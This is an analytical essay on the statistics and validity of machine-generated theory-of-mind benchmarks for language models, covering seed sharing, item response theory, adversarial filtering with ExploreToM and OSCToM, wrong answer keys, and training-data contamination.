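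Items can share a scene as well as a seed. The accomplice and harmful-intention families ask two questions about each scene, so a model that misunderstands a scene may get both wrong. Miller (2024) measured this effect with Anthropic models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Allowing for shared material tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. It hardly changed the standard error on RACE-H, another reading test. For the same reason, CogToM's Chinese and English versions of an item shouldn't count as separate items, nor should its five repeats of each question with the options reordered.

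Comparing two models is easier than measuring one, provided both answer the same items. Seeds that are hard for both models lower both scores, so part of the error cancels out. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference between the models question by question. If their scores have equal variance and correlate at 0.5 across items, this analysis halves the variance of the difference compared with an unpaired analysis. A seed that suits only one of the models can still make the comparison misleading, and adding more copies of that seed makes the misleading result look more certain.

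### Do benchmarks record the seed?

Estimating ρ requires knowing which items are siblings. Some generation methods provide this information automatically. Every BigToM item comes from one of 200 templates, and the CoMMET team gave Gemini one story at a time, so they knew the source of each new story.

CogToM's items are harder to group by the example they follow. Tong and colleagues' published prompt gives GPT-5.1 five example groups at once, and the output table it specifies has columns for the scene, question number, question, options and answer, but not for the example behind each scene. Such a column might not have helped much, since a new scene can take its plot from one example and its characters' relationship from another. Tong and colleagues have released their data, so researchers could group the items by similarity instead, but the groups would be approximate.

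*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a system that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, by urgency. A program produced a million examples in 130 seconds by adding greetings, times and closing remarks to a small stock of written sentences, or seeds. One seed about a fever and a rash became 446 messages, which Bayizere counts as a single observation. The evaluation set had 17,942 messages but only nine distinct sentences, so the project's checking program returned no verdict on it.

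Even with good labels, five or ten seeds are too few to estimate the uncertainty well from the family itself. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow for grouping. Qiu also tried resampling whole groups to get better intervals, but with ten mathematics templates the nominal 95% intervals contained the right score only 85% of the time. When all 40 programming tasks came from one repository, the intervals never contained the right score, because there was no second repository to compare it with.

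A family written by one language model has a similar problem at a higher level. If GPT-5.1's habits affect all 99 hinting items, test builders can't calculate from those items how different the score would have been with another author. They would need some items from a second model or, better, from people.

When there are few seeds, Qiu suggests estimating ρ from other data, either earlier results on the same benchmark or a pilot with several items from each of at least 15 sources. Tong and colleagues already have answers from 22 models, so they would need only seed labels to do this. The estimate would still be rough for any particular model, because ρ depends on the model as well as the items.

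### What educational testing adds

Educational testers were generating items long before language models could. Their theory of automatic item generation starts from an "item model", a question template that people have checked and a program fills in. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, *a* + *b* = ?, in which the program chooses the two numbers.

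Researchers call the features of an item that should affect its difficulty radicals, and those that shouldn't incidentals. Adding 27 and 48 is harder than adding 21 and 34 because it involves carrying, so carrying is a radical. Whether the child is adding apples or pears makes no difference, so the type of fruit is an incidental. If researchers have sorted the features correctly, they can predict how hard a new item will be before anyone takes it.

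For hinting items, a radical might be the number of steps from the remark to the wish behind it, and names would be incidentals. Settings and relationships are much harder to classify, because a change that would be harmless in an arithmetic problem can reverse the answer to a social question. Anna's remark that her train leaves at six is a hint when Dev is still on her sofa at midnight. If a generator turns Dev into the friend who is driving her to the station, the same remark is just useful information.

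Testers check their predictions with item response theory, which relates the chance of a correct answer to the person and the item. Isley and colleagues use the form

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(θ − β)])

where θ is the person's ability, β is the item's difficulty and α is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates people just above that difficulty from people just below it. A model with a family level replaces θ − β with

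θ + γ − μ − δ

Here μ is the average difficulty of the items from one item model or seed, δ is how far a particular item departs from that average, and γ is the test-taker's special strength or weakness on items from that seed. If δ is always close to zero, a tester can fairly swap one item for another from the same seed. Those items provide overlapping evidence when γ varies a lot, so an analysis that left γ out would count ten correct answers to near-copies as ten separate signs of general ability.

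Isley and colleagues' own statistical model has no family level, which suits exams whose questions are meant to differ from one another. OpenAI's o3-mini (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions for 71 American college classes from their course materials, and a second prompt had it reject weak ones. Once 20 questions had passed, it selected the ten it rated hardest. Another 20 classes, all in statistics, took questions experts had written for a standardised exam. The study included 1,686 students, and a shared preliminary test put their abilities on one scale.

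The generated questions were slightly easier than the experts' and discriminated slightly better, which is encouraging evidence that a language model can write individual questions that work on real people. But the comparison isn't clean, because the classes weren't randomly assigned and only the generated exams covered subjects other than statistics. It also can't show whether generating a hundred questions from one seed would be worth the effort.

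Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, address that question more directly. They generated banks of physics problems that test the same concept in different settings. In one bank, a traveller drags a backpack along a road in one problem and a dog pulls a sled over ice in another. A language model invented the settings, while Python code kept the angles, masses and forces within suitable limits and calculated the answers.

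More than 220 students took exams with problems drawn from 20 of these banks. A statistical test found no significant difference in difficulty within 15 of them. This is limited evidence that the problems in a bank are equally difficult, because only 5 to 20 students answered each one. With ten students per problem and an average success rate of 71%, chance alone would give the success rates a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and the observed average was 15. The bank with the largest spread, 26 points, showed no significant difference because it had 48 problems and only about five answers to each. The banks may well be uniform, but the test could have missed much larger differences.

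In one of the five uneven banks, a change of setting altered the reasoning a problem required. A boat coasts towards a dock and into a net, which stretches and brings it to rest. The reader has to realise that the water keeps slowing the boat while the net stretches, although the problem mentions drag only before the boat reaches the net. Qwen3-32B (2025) missed this, and the problem was also among the hardest in its bank for students. Changing the relationship between two characters can similarly alter the reasoning needed to understand a hint.

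### Can language models stand in for test-takers?

Testing every generated item on people is expensive, so several teams have asked whether language models could replace them. Liu and colleagues had 17 open models, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, answer the problems in 20 banks, 13 of which also had student results. Across those 13, the correlation between the models' and students' success rates ranged from −0.37 to 0.54. The models detected two of the three banks that were uneven for students and wrongly flagged two others. They were more useful for finding faults in the wording. For example, one problem about a stunt performer's fall didn't make clear where the height was measured from, which students had asked about during the exam.

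Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, gave 18 open models reading, history and economics questions and compared the probability each model gave to the right answer with the share of people who chose it. Agreement was best on reading questions for lower-intermediate learners of English, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.56. On some history questions for fourth-graders the correlation was negative, so the models tended to be surer of the answers that children found harder. Agreement was this weak even after they had adjusted each model's confidence to fit people's answers as closely as possible. They conclude that none of the 18 models is reliable enough to pilot a test.

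Asking a model to judge difficulty directly doesn't work much better. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, tested this on reading and writing questions from a college admission test, each already rated at one of three difficulty levels. GPT-4.1 (2025), the most accurate of the general-purpose models, chose the right level for 62% of them. GPT-5 (August 2025) labelled none of the hard questions as hard, and GPT-5.4 (2026) labelled fewer than one in twenty as hard. Both labelled more than half of the hard questions as easy.

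Wang and colleagues suggest that strong models can't identify what weaker readers would find hard. Telling GPT-5 to answer as a weak student improved its difficulty ratings considerably, but they were still only moderately accurate. CogToM's prompt left difficulty to GPT-5.1. Given these results, adding "make half of them hard" probably wouldn't have been enough to control difficulty.

### Should the families agree with one another?

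More items can make a family's score steadier without making it a better measure of social reasoning. One way to check is to see whether models that do well on hinting also do well on failed actions, accomplices and the other intention families. Tong and colleagues plot every model's score on every task, which is enough to calculate these correlations, but they mainly compare the tasks' average difficulty. An easy test and a hard one can still rank models in the same order, so comparing difficulty doesn't show whether the scores are correlated.

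The correlations would almost certainly be high, and they would be hard to interpret. Average scores on CogToM rose from 45–55% for the Llama-2 models (2023) to over 80% for Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.1 (both 2025). Newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, so their hinting scores would also correlate with their scores in arithmetic. A partial correlation removes the part that general capability explains:

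r_hi·g = (r_hi − r_hg r_ig) / √[(1 − r_hg²)(1 − r_ig²)]

Suppose that hinting and intention scores correlate at 0.80 across models, and that each correlates at 0.88 with general capability, measured with unrelated tests. The partial correlation between hinting and intention, controlling for general capability, is then only 0.11. With 22 models, its 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.5, so it would be hard to tell from the data whether the two scores reflect a shared social ability.

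Even that interval is too narrow, because the models are also related to one another. CogToM's 22 models come from seven developers, and eight of them are versions of Qwen. *GYROval* reports that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time give one 8–12% of the time.

Two features of CogToM would also distort the correlations. GPT-5.1 wrote nearly all the families in the same format, which would raise the correlations because models that handle its style well should do well on all of them. Many questions from tasks used in earlier benchmarks are so easy that the models averaged 90–100% on them, which would lower the correlations by leaving little variation in scores. Comparing hinting scores with scores on hints from another source would avoid the shared style, and using models of similar general capability would keep that capability from producing most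 of the agreement.

Theory-of-mind tests agree poorly in people too, so it isn't clear how much agreement to demand. The psychologists Katherine Rice Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay gave varied sets of these tests to preschoolers, older children and adults, and reported in 2019 that scores on different tests hardly correlated at any age.

Short tests contain a lot of noise, which weakens correlations. If half of the variation in each of two tests' scores is noise (a reliability of 0.5), the tests will correlate at only 0.5 even when they measure the same ability. The human results may also mean that theory of mind is a collection of loosely related skills. In that case, disagreement between generated families wouldn't show that generation had failed, and a single average over 46 tasks would have no clear meaning. Strong agreement between families would also need explaining, because it would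 mean that models differ from people. The obvious explanation would be general capability.

### The order in which children learn

Tong and colleagues also compared models with children. Children usually understand that others have different tastes before they can judge what others know, and they understand complex emotions later still. The team arranged six of CogToM's tasks in this order, from early childhood to about age six. If models developed as children do, their scores should fall from the first task to the last.

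Many models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Qwen-7B-Chat (2023) scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71%. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on the See-Know task, which involves judging what people know from what they have seen, and 96% on hidden emotions, which children master much later. If each task had 100 questions from ten seeds and ρ were 0.3, the standard error of that 34-point difference would be about 10 points, so the choice of seeds probably doesn't explain it.

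Tong and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that models imitate theory of mind through patterns in language, without the grounding in perception that children have. That is possible, and written stories describe people hiding their feelings far more often than they describe who can see into a box. But the scores depend on the items as well as on ability. The order comes from children who took the original tasks, with real objects and people, so their results can't show how hard GPT-5.1's written versions are. Giving the new items to children old enough to follow them would show whether the order holds for the written versions.

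Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5% on the task about people's different tastes, where a model that guessed among the four options, or always chose the same letter, would get about 25%. It nearly always chose a wrong answer, so its score also seems to reflect something other than an undeveloped ability. The model may have been following a misleading cue or answering a different question from the one intended. Its wrong choices would be more informative than its place in the sequence.

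The test prompt may also have contributed, because it told every model to give only the letter of its answer, without explanation or reasoning. A model may recognise a hidden emotion at once from the wording, but working out who knows what can take several steps, so this instruction could lower See-Know scores more than hidden-emotion scores. Reasoning helped Claude with de Haan and colleagues' transparent box, but it doesn't always help, as o3-mini's poor results on true beliefs show. Running the six tasks again with reasoning allowed would take little work and would show how much of the reversal comes from the prompt.

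## What happens when items are kept because models fail them?

If nearly every model answers every item in a family correctly, the family can't show which model is better. Many of CogToM's questions from older types of task are close to this point. An obvious remedy is to generate more items than necessary and use a model's mistakes to choose which ones to keep. Researchers call this adversarial filtering.

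Test builders can use model failures to select items in several ways. They can run a simple program that looks only for cues, such as length or word choice, and discard the items it solves. This mostly removes items whose answers can be guessed from those cues. They can also show whole items to a capable model and keep only those it fails, which selects for every kind of difficulty, including difficulty caused by a bad answer key. Finally, they can use a program that writes stories step by step, steering towards ones that a chosen model gets wrong.

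### Filters against surface cues

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method. Its questions ask what happens next in a video. In one, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage, and the right answer is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. The right endings came from the videos' captions. A language model wrote 1,023 alternative endings for each scene, and the filter chose which to use as distractors.

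The filter combined four small models that were given only stylistic features, such as an ending's length and its most common words. In each round, Zellers and colleagues trained the filter on part of the data and tested whether it could pick out the real endings in the rest. When it easily identified a generated ending, they replaced that ending with a more convincing one. The filter's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then checked the results. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of 2018 answered less than 60% correctly.

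The design is sound because a filter that uses only style can't understand the scene, so any cue it detects is an unwanted one. But it removes only the cues it can detect. *HellaSwag* (2019) reports that BERT, released later in 2018, soon scored over 86% on the original questions. The paper introduced a successor dataset that used stronger models as filters. People again found the questions easy, scoring about 95%, while the models of the time scored below 50%.

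Filtering HellaSwag against older models didn't protect it from newer ones. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the context from its questions and left only the endings. Qwen2.5-32B (2024) chose the right ending about 62% of the time, compared with 84% with the context and 25% for guessing. A 2018 model had written the distractors, and many are absurd enough for a newer model to reject without the context. One recommends a choice of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Test builders therefore need to repeat the options-only check with each generation of models, even on filtered sets.

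*WinoGrande* (2019) proposed a cheaper filter, AFLite, which discards whole items. A language model turns each item into a list of numbers, and AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data. An item's predictability score is

p(i) = correct predictions for item *i* / all predictions for item *i*

counting only classifiers that did not train on that item. AFLite removes the most predictable items and repeats the process.

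Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested AFLite on artificial data with a cue planted in 75% of the examples. AFLite removed many of those examples, and a program that could learn the real pattern still solved the rest. They also filtered SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The best models of 2020 fell from 92% to 62% accuracy, while people continued to do well.

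The numbers AFLite uses come from a capable model, so they can represent meaning as well as style. If they represent an item's meaning well enough, AFLite may remove the item because it is easy rather than because it contains a cue.

### Is the filter fair to the model behind it?

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite with 18 models on four datasets, including Social IQa, the questions about everyday situations. Filtering with stronger models left items that were harder for all the models. On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, a 2021 version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. Guessing would give about 33%.

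When the filter used the same underlying model as the one being tested, that model usually dropped several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Some of this is probably noise, because a few lucky guesses can change the order when all the scores are close to chance. On Social IQa, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

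For SNLI and MNLI, Phang and colleagues also had five people's answers to every item. The stronger the filter model, the less those people agreed about the items that remained after filtering. Such items might be difficult, ambiguous or wrongly keyed, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which. The Social IQa answers came without data on agreement, but social questions seem at least as likely to produce disagreement. If a filter model chose at random between two defensible answers to the question about Zhiwei and his eavesdropper, it would fail half the time, so a filter would keep that item five times as often as a clear one that the model fails 10% of the time.

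### How ExploreToM searches for failures

ExploreToM, whose small programming language keeps a record of every character's beliefs, doesn't wait for hard stories to turn up. Sclar and colleagues use A* search, a standard method for finding a good route through a large number of possibilities. Here each point on the route is a partial story, and each step adds a few actions to it. The program gives every partial story *s* a score, and lower is better:

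f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

The cost g(s) is the target model's accuracy on the questions about the story so far. The other term, h(s), estimates whether the story can still meet the user's conditions, such as having three characters and two rooms:

h(s) = α(1 − c/P)

The program samples P random continuations of the story and counts how many meet the conditions (c). The weight α determines how much c matters. In the experiments, α was 0.1, P was 50 and each step added three actions.

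The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty story and generate several possible openings.
2. Ask the target model questions about each opening and calculate f.
3. Take the partial story with the lowest f and extend it in several ways.
4. Score the extensions and again continue from the lowest f, which may belong to a story set aside earlier.
5. Stop when a story meets all the conditions or the budget of 50 scored stories runs out.

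Suppose the target model answers 60% of the questions about one partial story correctly, and 40 of the story's 50 continuations meet the user's conditions. Its f is 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.62. For a second partial story, the model answers 50% correctly but only five of the 50 continuations meet the conditions, so f is 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.59. The program extends the second story first because its f is lower. With α at 0.1, the user's conditions can change f by at most 0.1, so the model's mistakes mostly determine which story the program extends.

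A* normally adds up a score for each step of a route and, with a suitable estimate, guarantees the route with the lowest total. Accuracy doesn't add up in this way, so ExploreToM has no guarantee of finding the hardest story. Sclar and colleagues also generated stories without the search, on the same budget, and kept the hardest. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (2024) scored only two points higher on these than on the A* stories, which were 1.6 actions shorter on average. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from selecting hard stories, not from how the program finds them.

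### What do 0% and 9% mean?

ExploreToM is best known for reporting accuracy as low as 0% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 9% for GPT-4o, which the team tested in December 2024. These are each model's worst results among 18 combinations of permitted actions, with 90 stories for each combination. Llama scored 0% on stories in which people move objects between containers and someone may be watching in secret or distracted. GPT-4o scored 9% when objects also moved between rooms. On stories about private conversations without secret observers, Llama scored 75% and GPT-4o scored 77%. Averaged over the 18 combinations, Llama scored about 30% and GPT-4o about 38%.

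Even the averages don't estimate how the models would do on ordinary stories, because the search chose stories for their low scores. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, every story has ten questions, and all stories are equally hard. Its lowest score across 50 stories will still typically be about 50%. A test builder who reported that figure would be reporting an effect of selection, since the model's ability is 80% on every story.

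Some of ExploreToM's difficulty may come from the particular wording of its stories. After Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct turned the bare lists of actions into prose, average accuracy on the stories the search had found for it rose by 12 points, to 61%. For one set of stories, it rose from 12% to 73%. Sclar and colleagues attribute the rise partly to prose that makes characters' beliefs more explicit. But if a search picks stories because a model failed one wording, scores should improve somewhat with any new wording. Retesting with only the names and objects replaced would show how much of the difficulty comes from the story's structure.

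The team also gave each model's stories to the other models, using a random sample of 1,000 questions about beliefs for each set:

| Stories found to defeat | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (2024) | GPT-4o (December 2024) | Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 57% | 68% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 61% | 32% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 68% | 74% | 30% |

Every model did worst on the stories selected to be hard for it, as expected from Phang and colleagues' results. GPT-4o scored seven points lower on the stories selected for it than on those selected for Llama. The stories were still hard for the other models, so the search evidently found difficulties that aren't specific to one model. The scores are higher than the averages above, perhaps partly because the sample includes questions about what one character thinks another believes, which the search didn't try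 to make hard.

ExploreToM has an advantage over most filtered tests because people almost always agreed with its answer key on questions from stories that its search had already selected. The questions covered only 12 stories, but the agreement is good evidence that the search was not simply collecting bad answer keys. A score of zero on such stories does show that a model has a real weakness somewhere, but not how often that weakness matters.

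### What OSCToM rewards

Asking a large model about thousands of partial stories is slow. *OSCToM* (Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the search with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries sequences of actions and learns which ones earn a reward. The 15 actions include lying about an object's location, watching through a one-way mirror and a "double bluff", in which one character gets another to pass a lie to a third.

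OSCToM mainly targets "observer-self conflict", in which a character attributes a belief to someone else while believing something different. Such conflicts are common in false-belief stories. In the apple example, Charles knows that the apple is in the bag and that Anne thinks it is in the drawer. OSCToM tries to build longer chains of this kind, with up to four layers of belief.

To calculate the reward, Srishty and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B (2024) annotate 10,000 stories and trained six small models to imitate its judgements. This cut the time to evaluate a story from about 14 seconds to less than a twentieth of a second. One small model rejects stories without a false belief. The other five give scores between 0 and 1, which combine as

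R = 0.40 S_conflict + 0.30 S_depth + 0.15 S_deception + 0.075 S_social + 0.075 S_time

The terms measure observer-self conflict, layers of belief, the density of lies and tricks, communication between characters, and relevant changes over time.

None of these terms measures whether models answer questions about the story incorrectly. A story with full marks for conflict and depth earns at least 0.70 even if every model answers all its questions correctly, while a short, plain story that every model fails could earn much less. The reward therefore favours features that its designers expect to make stories hard, and small models that imitate a larger one score those features. The designers' expectation is reasonable, but language models were poor at judging the difficulty of exam questions.

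The difficulty labels on the 15,000 finished stories have the same limitation. Srishty and colleagues divide the stories into five levels at fixed percentiles of the reward score, so about a fifth will be in the hardest level however difficult they actually are. They use the stories for training and report no model's accuracy on them. They also warn that the generator may learn to produce stories that are complicated in form but require little reasoning. Giving a few hundred stories to several models and to people would test whether a higher reward predicts more mistakes.

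### How a filter collects wrong keys

Wrong answer keys do little harm in an ordinary test, but they can become a major problem when a test builder keeps only the items a model fails. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 four-option items have wrong keys, that a model finds the true answer 90% of the time, and that the builder keeps every item the model appears to fail.

- Of the 950 sound items, the model fails 10%, so the builder keeps 95.
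- On the 50 items with wrong keys, the model gives the true answer 45 times and is marked wrong each time. It makes a mistake on the other five and matches the wrong key on about a third of those, so the builder keeps about 48 of the 50.

The filtered set has about 143 items, and 34% of them have wrong answer keys, up from 5% before filtering. A model that always gave the true answer would score only 66%.

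In general, if *w* is the share of wrong keys and *a* is the model's chance of finding the true answer, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

wr / [wr + (1 − w)(1 − a)], where r = a + ⅔(1 − a)

When items are kept because a model fails them, the share with wrong answer keys grows as the model improves. A better model makes fewer mistakes on sound items, so fewer of those are kept, but its answers still differ from nearly all the wrong keys.

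| Filter model finds the true answer | Items kept | Kept items with wrong keys | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 423 | 43 | 10% |
| 90% of the time | 143 | 48 | 34% |
| 98% of the time | 69 | 50 | 72% |

Real benchmarks show the same pattern. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to leading models of January 2025 and inspected every question that at least one model failed. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or keys accounted for more than half of the models' failures. In one faulty item, somebody has 14 bags of cookies, the question is how many bags of cookies there are, and the keyed answer is 2.

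Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, is a closer parallel because its organisers screened out questions that leading models could answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible answers. In a larger audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) approved only 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. After revision, eight leading models scored 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the auditors had found a fault in the wording or the answer.

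This can't all be attributed to the screening. Very hard questions are also hard to write correct answer keys for, and nobody audited the questions that the organisers screened out. Some of the rise may come from clearer wording, and Zhai and colleagues used models to help check and repair questions, which could have favoured answers that models prefer. The results still show that a test made of hard questions badly needs checking.

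### Are CogToM's harder tasks better?

Tong and colleagues treated difficulty as a sign of quality in CogToM, though they didn't select its items for model failure. Earlier benchmarks had covered 28 of its 46 tasks, and the other 18 were new to such benchmarks. For each question, they averaged the accuracy of all 22 models. These averages clustered between 90% and 100% for the existing tasks, but many were between 0% and 60% for the new ones. Tong and colleagues concluded that the new tasks distinguish better between models.

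Before repairs, the final reviewers also found more defects in the new tasks, affecting about 8% of the questions in an average new task and about 4% in an average existing one. Some of the extra difficulty might therefore come from unclear questions, although the released versions should have fewer defects.

Two of the new tasks show why the reasons for low scores need to be examined case by case. On the task about people's different tastes, models averaged about 60% accuracy. Both students agreed on every question and the reviewer found no defects, so incorrect answer keys can't explain the models' errors. Another new task, inspired by the story of the blind men and the elephant, tests whether models can predict if someone who relies on a single sense will misunderstand an object. Models averaged about 50%, but the students agreed on only 71% of the questions, and the reviewer found defects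 in 28%. Low scores on that task could reflect poor reasoning, ambiguity or both.

The average score also doesn't show whether a question separates good models from bad ones. A question that all the 2023 models fail and all the 2025 models pass might average 50%, and so might one that every model answers by guessing between two plausible options. Only the first is useful for comparing models, though it would be too easy for the newest ones.

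A better measure is whether models that score high on the rest of the test are more likely to get the question right. A wrong answer key often reverses this, because better models find the true answer more often and so are marked wrong more often. Tong and colleagues have answers from models of widely varying ability, so they could calculate this measure for all 8,513 questions and have people reread the ones where better models did worse.

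### When filtering is worth doing

The best argument for filtering is that easy items take effort without revealing much about the models. If two models score 98% and 99% on a family of 100 items, they differ by only one answer, and harder items would compare them better. Filtering can also uncover weaknesses that an average hides. Vendrow and colleagues inspected model failures, including one on a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which "turned out to be a bad idea, because it got full of ink". When asked what got full of ink, o3-mini (January 2025), DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and most of the other models they tested answered incorrectly. The answer key is correct, so the mistake was plainly the models'.

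I expect filtering to do more harm to hinting and action prediction items than to belief items with computed answer keys. Models already understand familiar hints, such as a complaint about the cold beside an open window. A filter would discard those and keep remarks that are obscure, tied to one culture, or open to several readings. The remaining items would be harder but would no longer represent how people usually hint.

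People should therefore check the items after filtering, even if they checked the whole set before. In the worked example, an earlier review might have found a 5% rate of wrong keys acceptable. The filtered set is small enough to check thoroughly, since collecting ten answers to each of the 143 items would take only 1,430 answers. The people answering shouldn't see the key or the model's answer. Mixing in some items that the model passed would show whether people also find the filtered ones harder or less clear.

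Using several filter models makes the test fairer, but how the builder combines them matters. If the builder in the worked example kept only items that three equally good models all failed, and the models' mistakes were unrelated, about one sound item and 45 items with wrong keys would remain. Real models share many mistakes, so the result would be less extreme, but the filter would still favour items with wrong keys. It would be better to divide the candidate items among the models and have each one filter its own portion, which would spread the disadvantage across them. As Phang and colleagues point out, combining filters doesn't solve the problem of items that people disagree about.

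When nearly every model fails an item, that is a better reason to check the answer key than to keep the item. Before analysing its results, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found and corrected two wrong keys among the 25 such questions in a high-school exam. Most of the other questions were hard or depended on a picture.

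Test builders should also report results on a random sample of the unfiltered items. In the worked example, the filter model scores zero on the filtered set because the set contains only items it failed, but it would score about 86% on the original 1,000 items. A reader who saw only the zero might think the model couldn't understand hints at all. The number of discarded items is also informative, because 143 failures would be a failure rate of about 14% among 1,000 candidates but only about 0.14% among 100,000.

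## Are generated items free of contamination and self-bias?

One of the main reasons to generate tests is to get new items. A model released last year can't have been trained on a hint generated today. But contamination also includes training on items very similar to a test item, and a model's training data can contain many of these even when the test item is new.

Take the ToMi story in which Carter moves a potato from a green suitcase to a green envelope while Abigail is out. A model may have met it at any of four levels:

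- the exact story, perhaps with its answer
- the seed behind it, the psychologists' tale of Sally, whose ball Anne moves while she is away
- the template, in which someone leaves, an object moves and the right answer is the old location
- the generator, if a developer has trained the model on thousands of stories from the same program

Rewording a test item prevents a model from reciting a memorized answer, but doesn't fully remove the advantage of having seen similar items. If the potato in a story becomes a wristwatch, a model that remembers the Sally-Anne test still knows which events matter. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which training on masked or reworked test items raised scores almost as much as training on clean examples of the same task.

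### Looking for the items in training data

Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers look for signs of it in a model's behaviour. *XToM* (2025), a theory-of-mind benchmark in several languages, applied two such checks. In the first, run for 100 trials, the tester asks the model to produce examples from a benchmark. In the second, run on 100 stories, the tester supplies the opening of a published story and asks for the rest.

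A model that can recite the rest of a story has almost certainly seen it, but one that can't may still have learned from it, just as a student may remember the solution to a problem but not its wording. Chan, Chung and colleagues (2026) adapted stories from BigToM and OpenToM for *MuSeToM* and report no direct contamination by those stories in the models they checked. This is reassuring about the exact stories but gives little evidence on whether the models had learned the templates.

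*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes another check, which compares the probability a model gives to text in its published order with the probability after shuffling. A large change suggests that the model saw the published order in training. This works only if the tester can see the probabilities, and *Beyond the Black Box* notes that later training on human feedback can erase the signal. The survey also lists TS-Guessing, in which the tester hides a wrong answer option and asks the model to fill it in. This would suit CogToM well because its wrong options can be impossible to guess from the story. For example, one wrong option for the story about Chen Wei and the half-price chicken is about political news.

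Benchmarks also reuse one another's items, which makes exposure to the seeds more likely. All 895 stories in OmniToM, including the hinting stories, come from ToMBench, which had been public since 2024. Bawatneh and colleagues ask instead for a list of what each character believes, so ToMBench's answer key doesn't supply the whole answer. The key would still help with a hinting story, because what the speaker meant is likely to be on the list.

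Chan and colleagues changed their borrowed stories more thoroughly. Noor, the barista from BigToM, tastes almond in the cappuccino foam in one version and sees a carton of almond milk nearby in the other. Only the taste gives her a good reason to stop believing that she used oat milk. A model that has only memorized that Noor's milk was swapped can't get both versions right.

### Old hints and new ones

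In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues tested for recall by adding new items to published tests. For the hinting test, they added six new items to Corcoran's ten. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 took the test in April 2023 and Llama-2-70B-chat took it that autumn, 15 times each, and 48 people also took it. A model that relied on memory should have done worse on the new items than on Corcoran's.

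Llama-2 did better on the new hints than on the originals, and the two GPT models showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5 did worse on new items in another test, about faux pas, but it had scored so badly on the originals that familiarity with them is unlikely to explain the drop.

Equal scores on the old and new hints are useful evidence against simple recall, but weaker than they seem. People found the new hints easier, so a model with no memory of the old ones should have done better on the new ones too, unless it was already near the top of the scale. Equal scores could therefore mean that familiarity raised the model's score on the old hints somewhat. GPT-4's results were 0.91 times as likely if its scores on the two sets differed as if they didn't, which hardly favours either conclusion.

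The order of the items was another problem, because the old hints always came before the new ones in the same chat and gave the models practice. GPT-3.5 made more mistakes early in the irony test than later, which suggests that practice can help. The 15 repeats show how consistently a model answers the six new hints, but not how well it would answer others.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report the criticism that these scores overestimate GPT-4 because the published tests were probably in its training data. The new items address part of that criticism for hinting. Strachan and colleagues consider new wording a convincing control for hinting, where the model must explain the remark in its own words, but a limited one for tests with a regular structure.

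Their faux pas test shows why. In one story, Lisa tells Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, and the question is whether Lisa knew they were new. The correct answer to this question is "no" in every story, old or new, so a model that always attributed ignorance would get full marks on any number of reworded items. Llama-2 got a perfect score in all but one of its runs, better than people did. The researchers then wrote stories in which a remark implied that the speaker did know. In one, Amanda asks Michael at a school reunion whether he still writes poetry, so she evidently remembers him. Llama-2's answers to such stories did not differ reliably from its answers when Amanda only asked where the bar was.

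### Did training teach a skill or a format?

Two training experiments show how much a model can gain on a test without being trained on its items. Sclar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) on 79,700 questions and answers about ExploreToM stories, and its accuracy on ToMi rose by 27 points. Srishty and colleagues trained the same model on OSCToM stories, which contain many lies and conflicting beliefs, and report that it scored 76% on FANToM, a test built from conversations that people join and leave.

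| Test | Before and after ExploreToM training | Before and after OSCToM training |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% → 95% | 64.3% → 79.5% |
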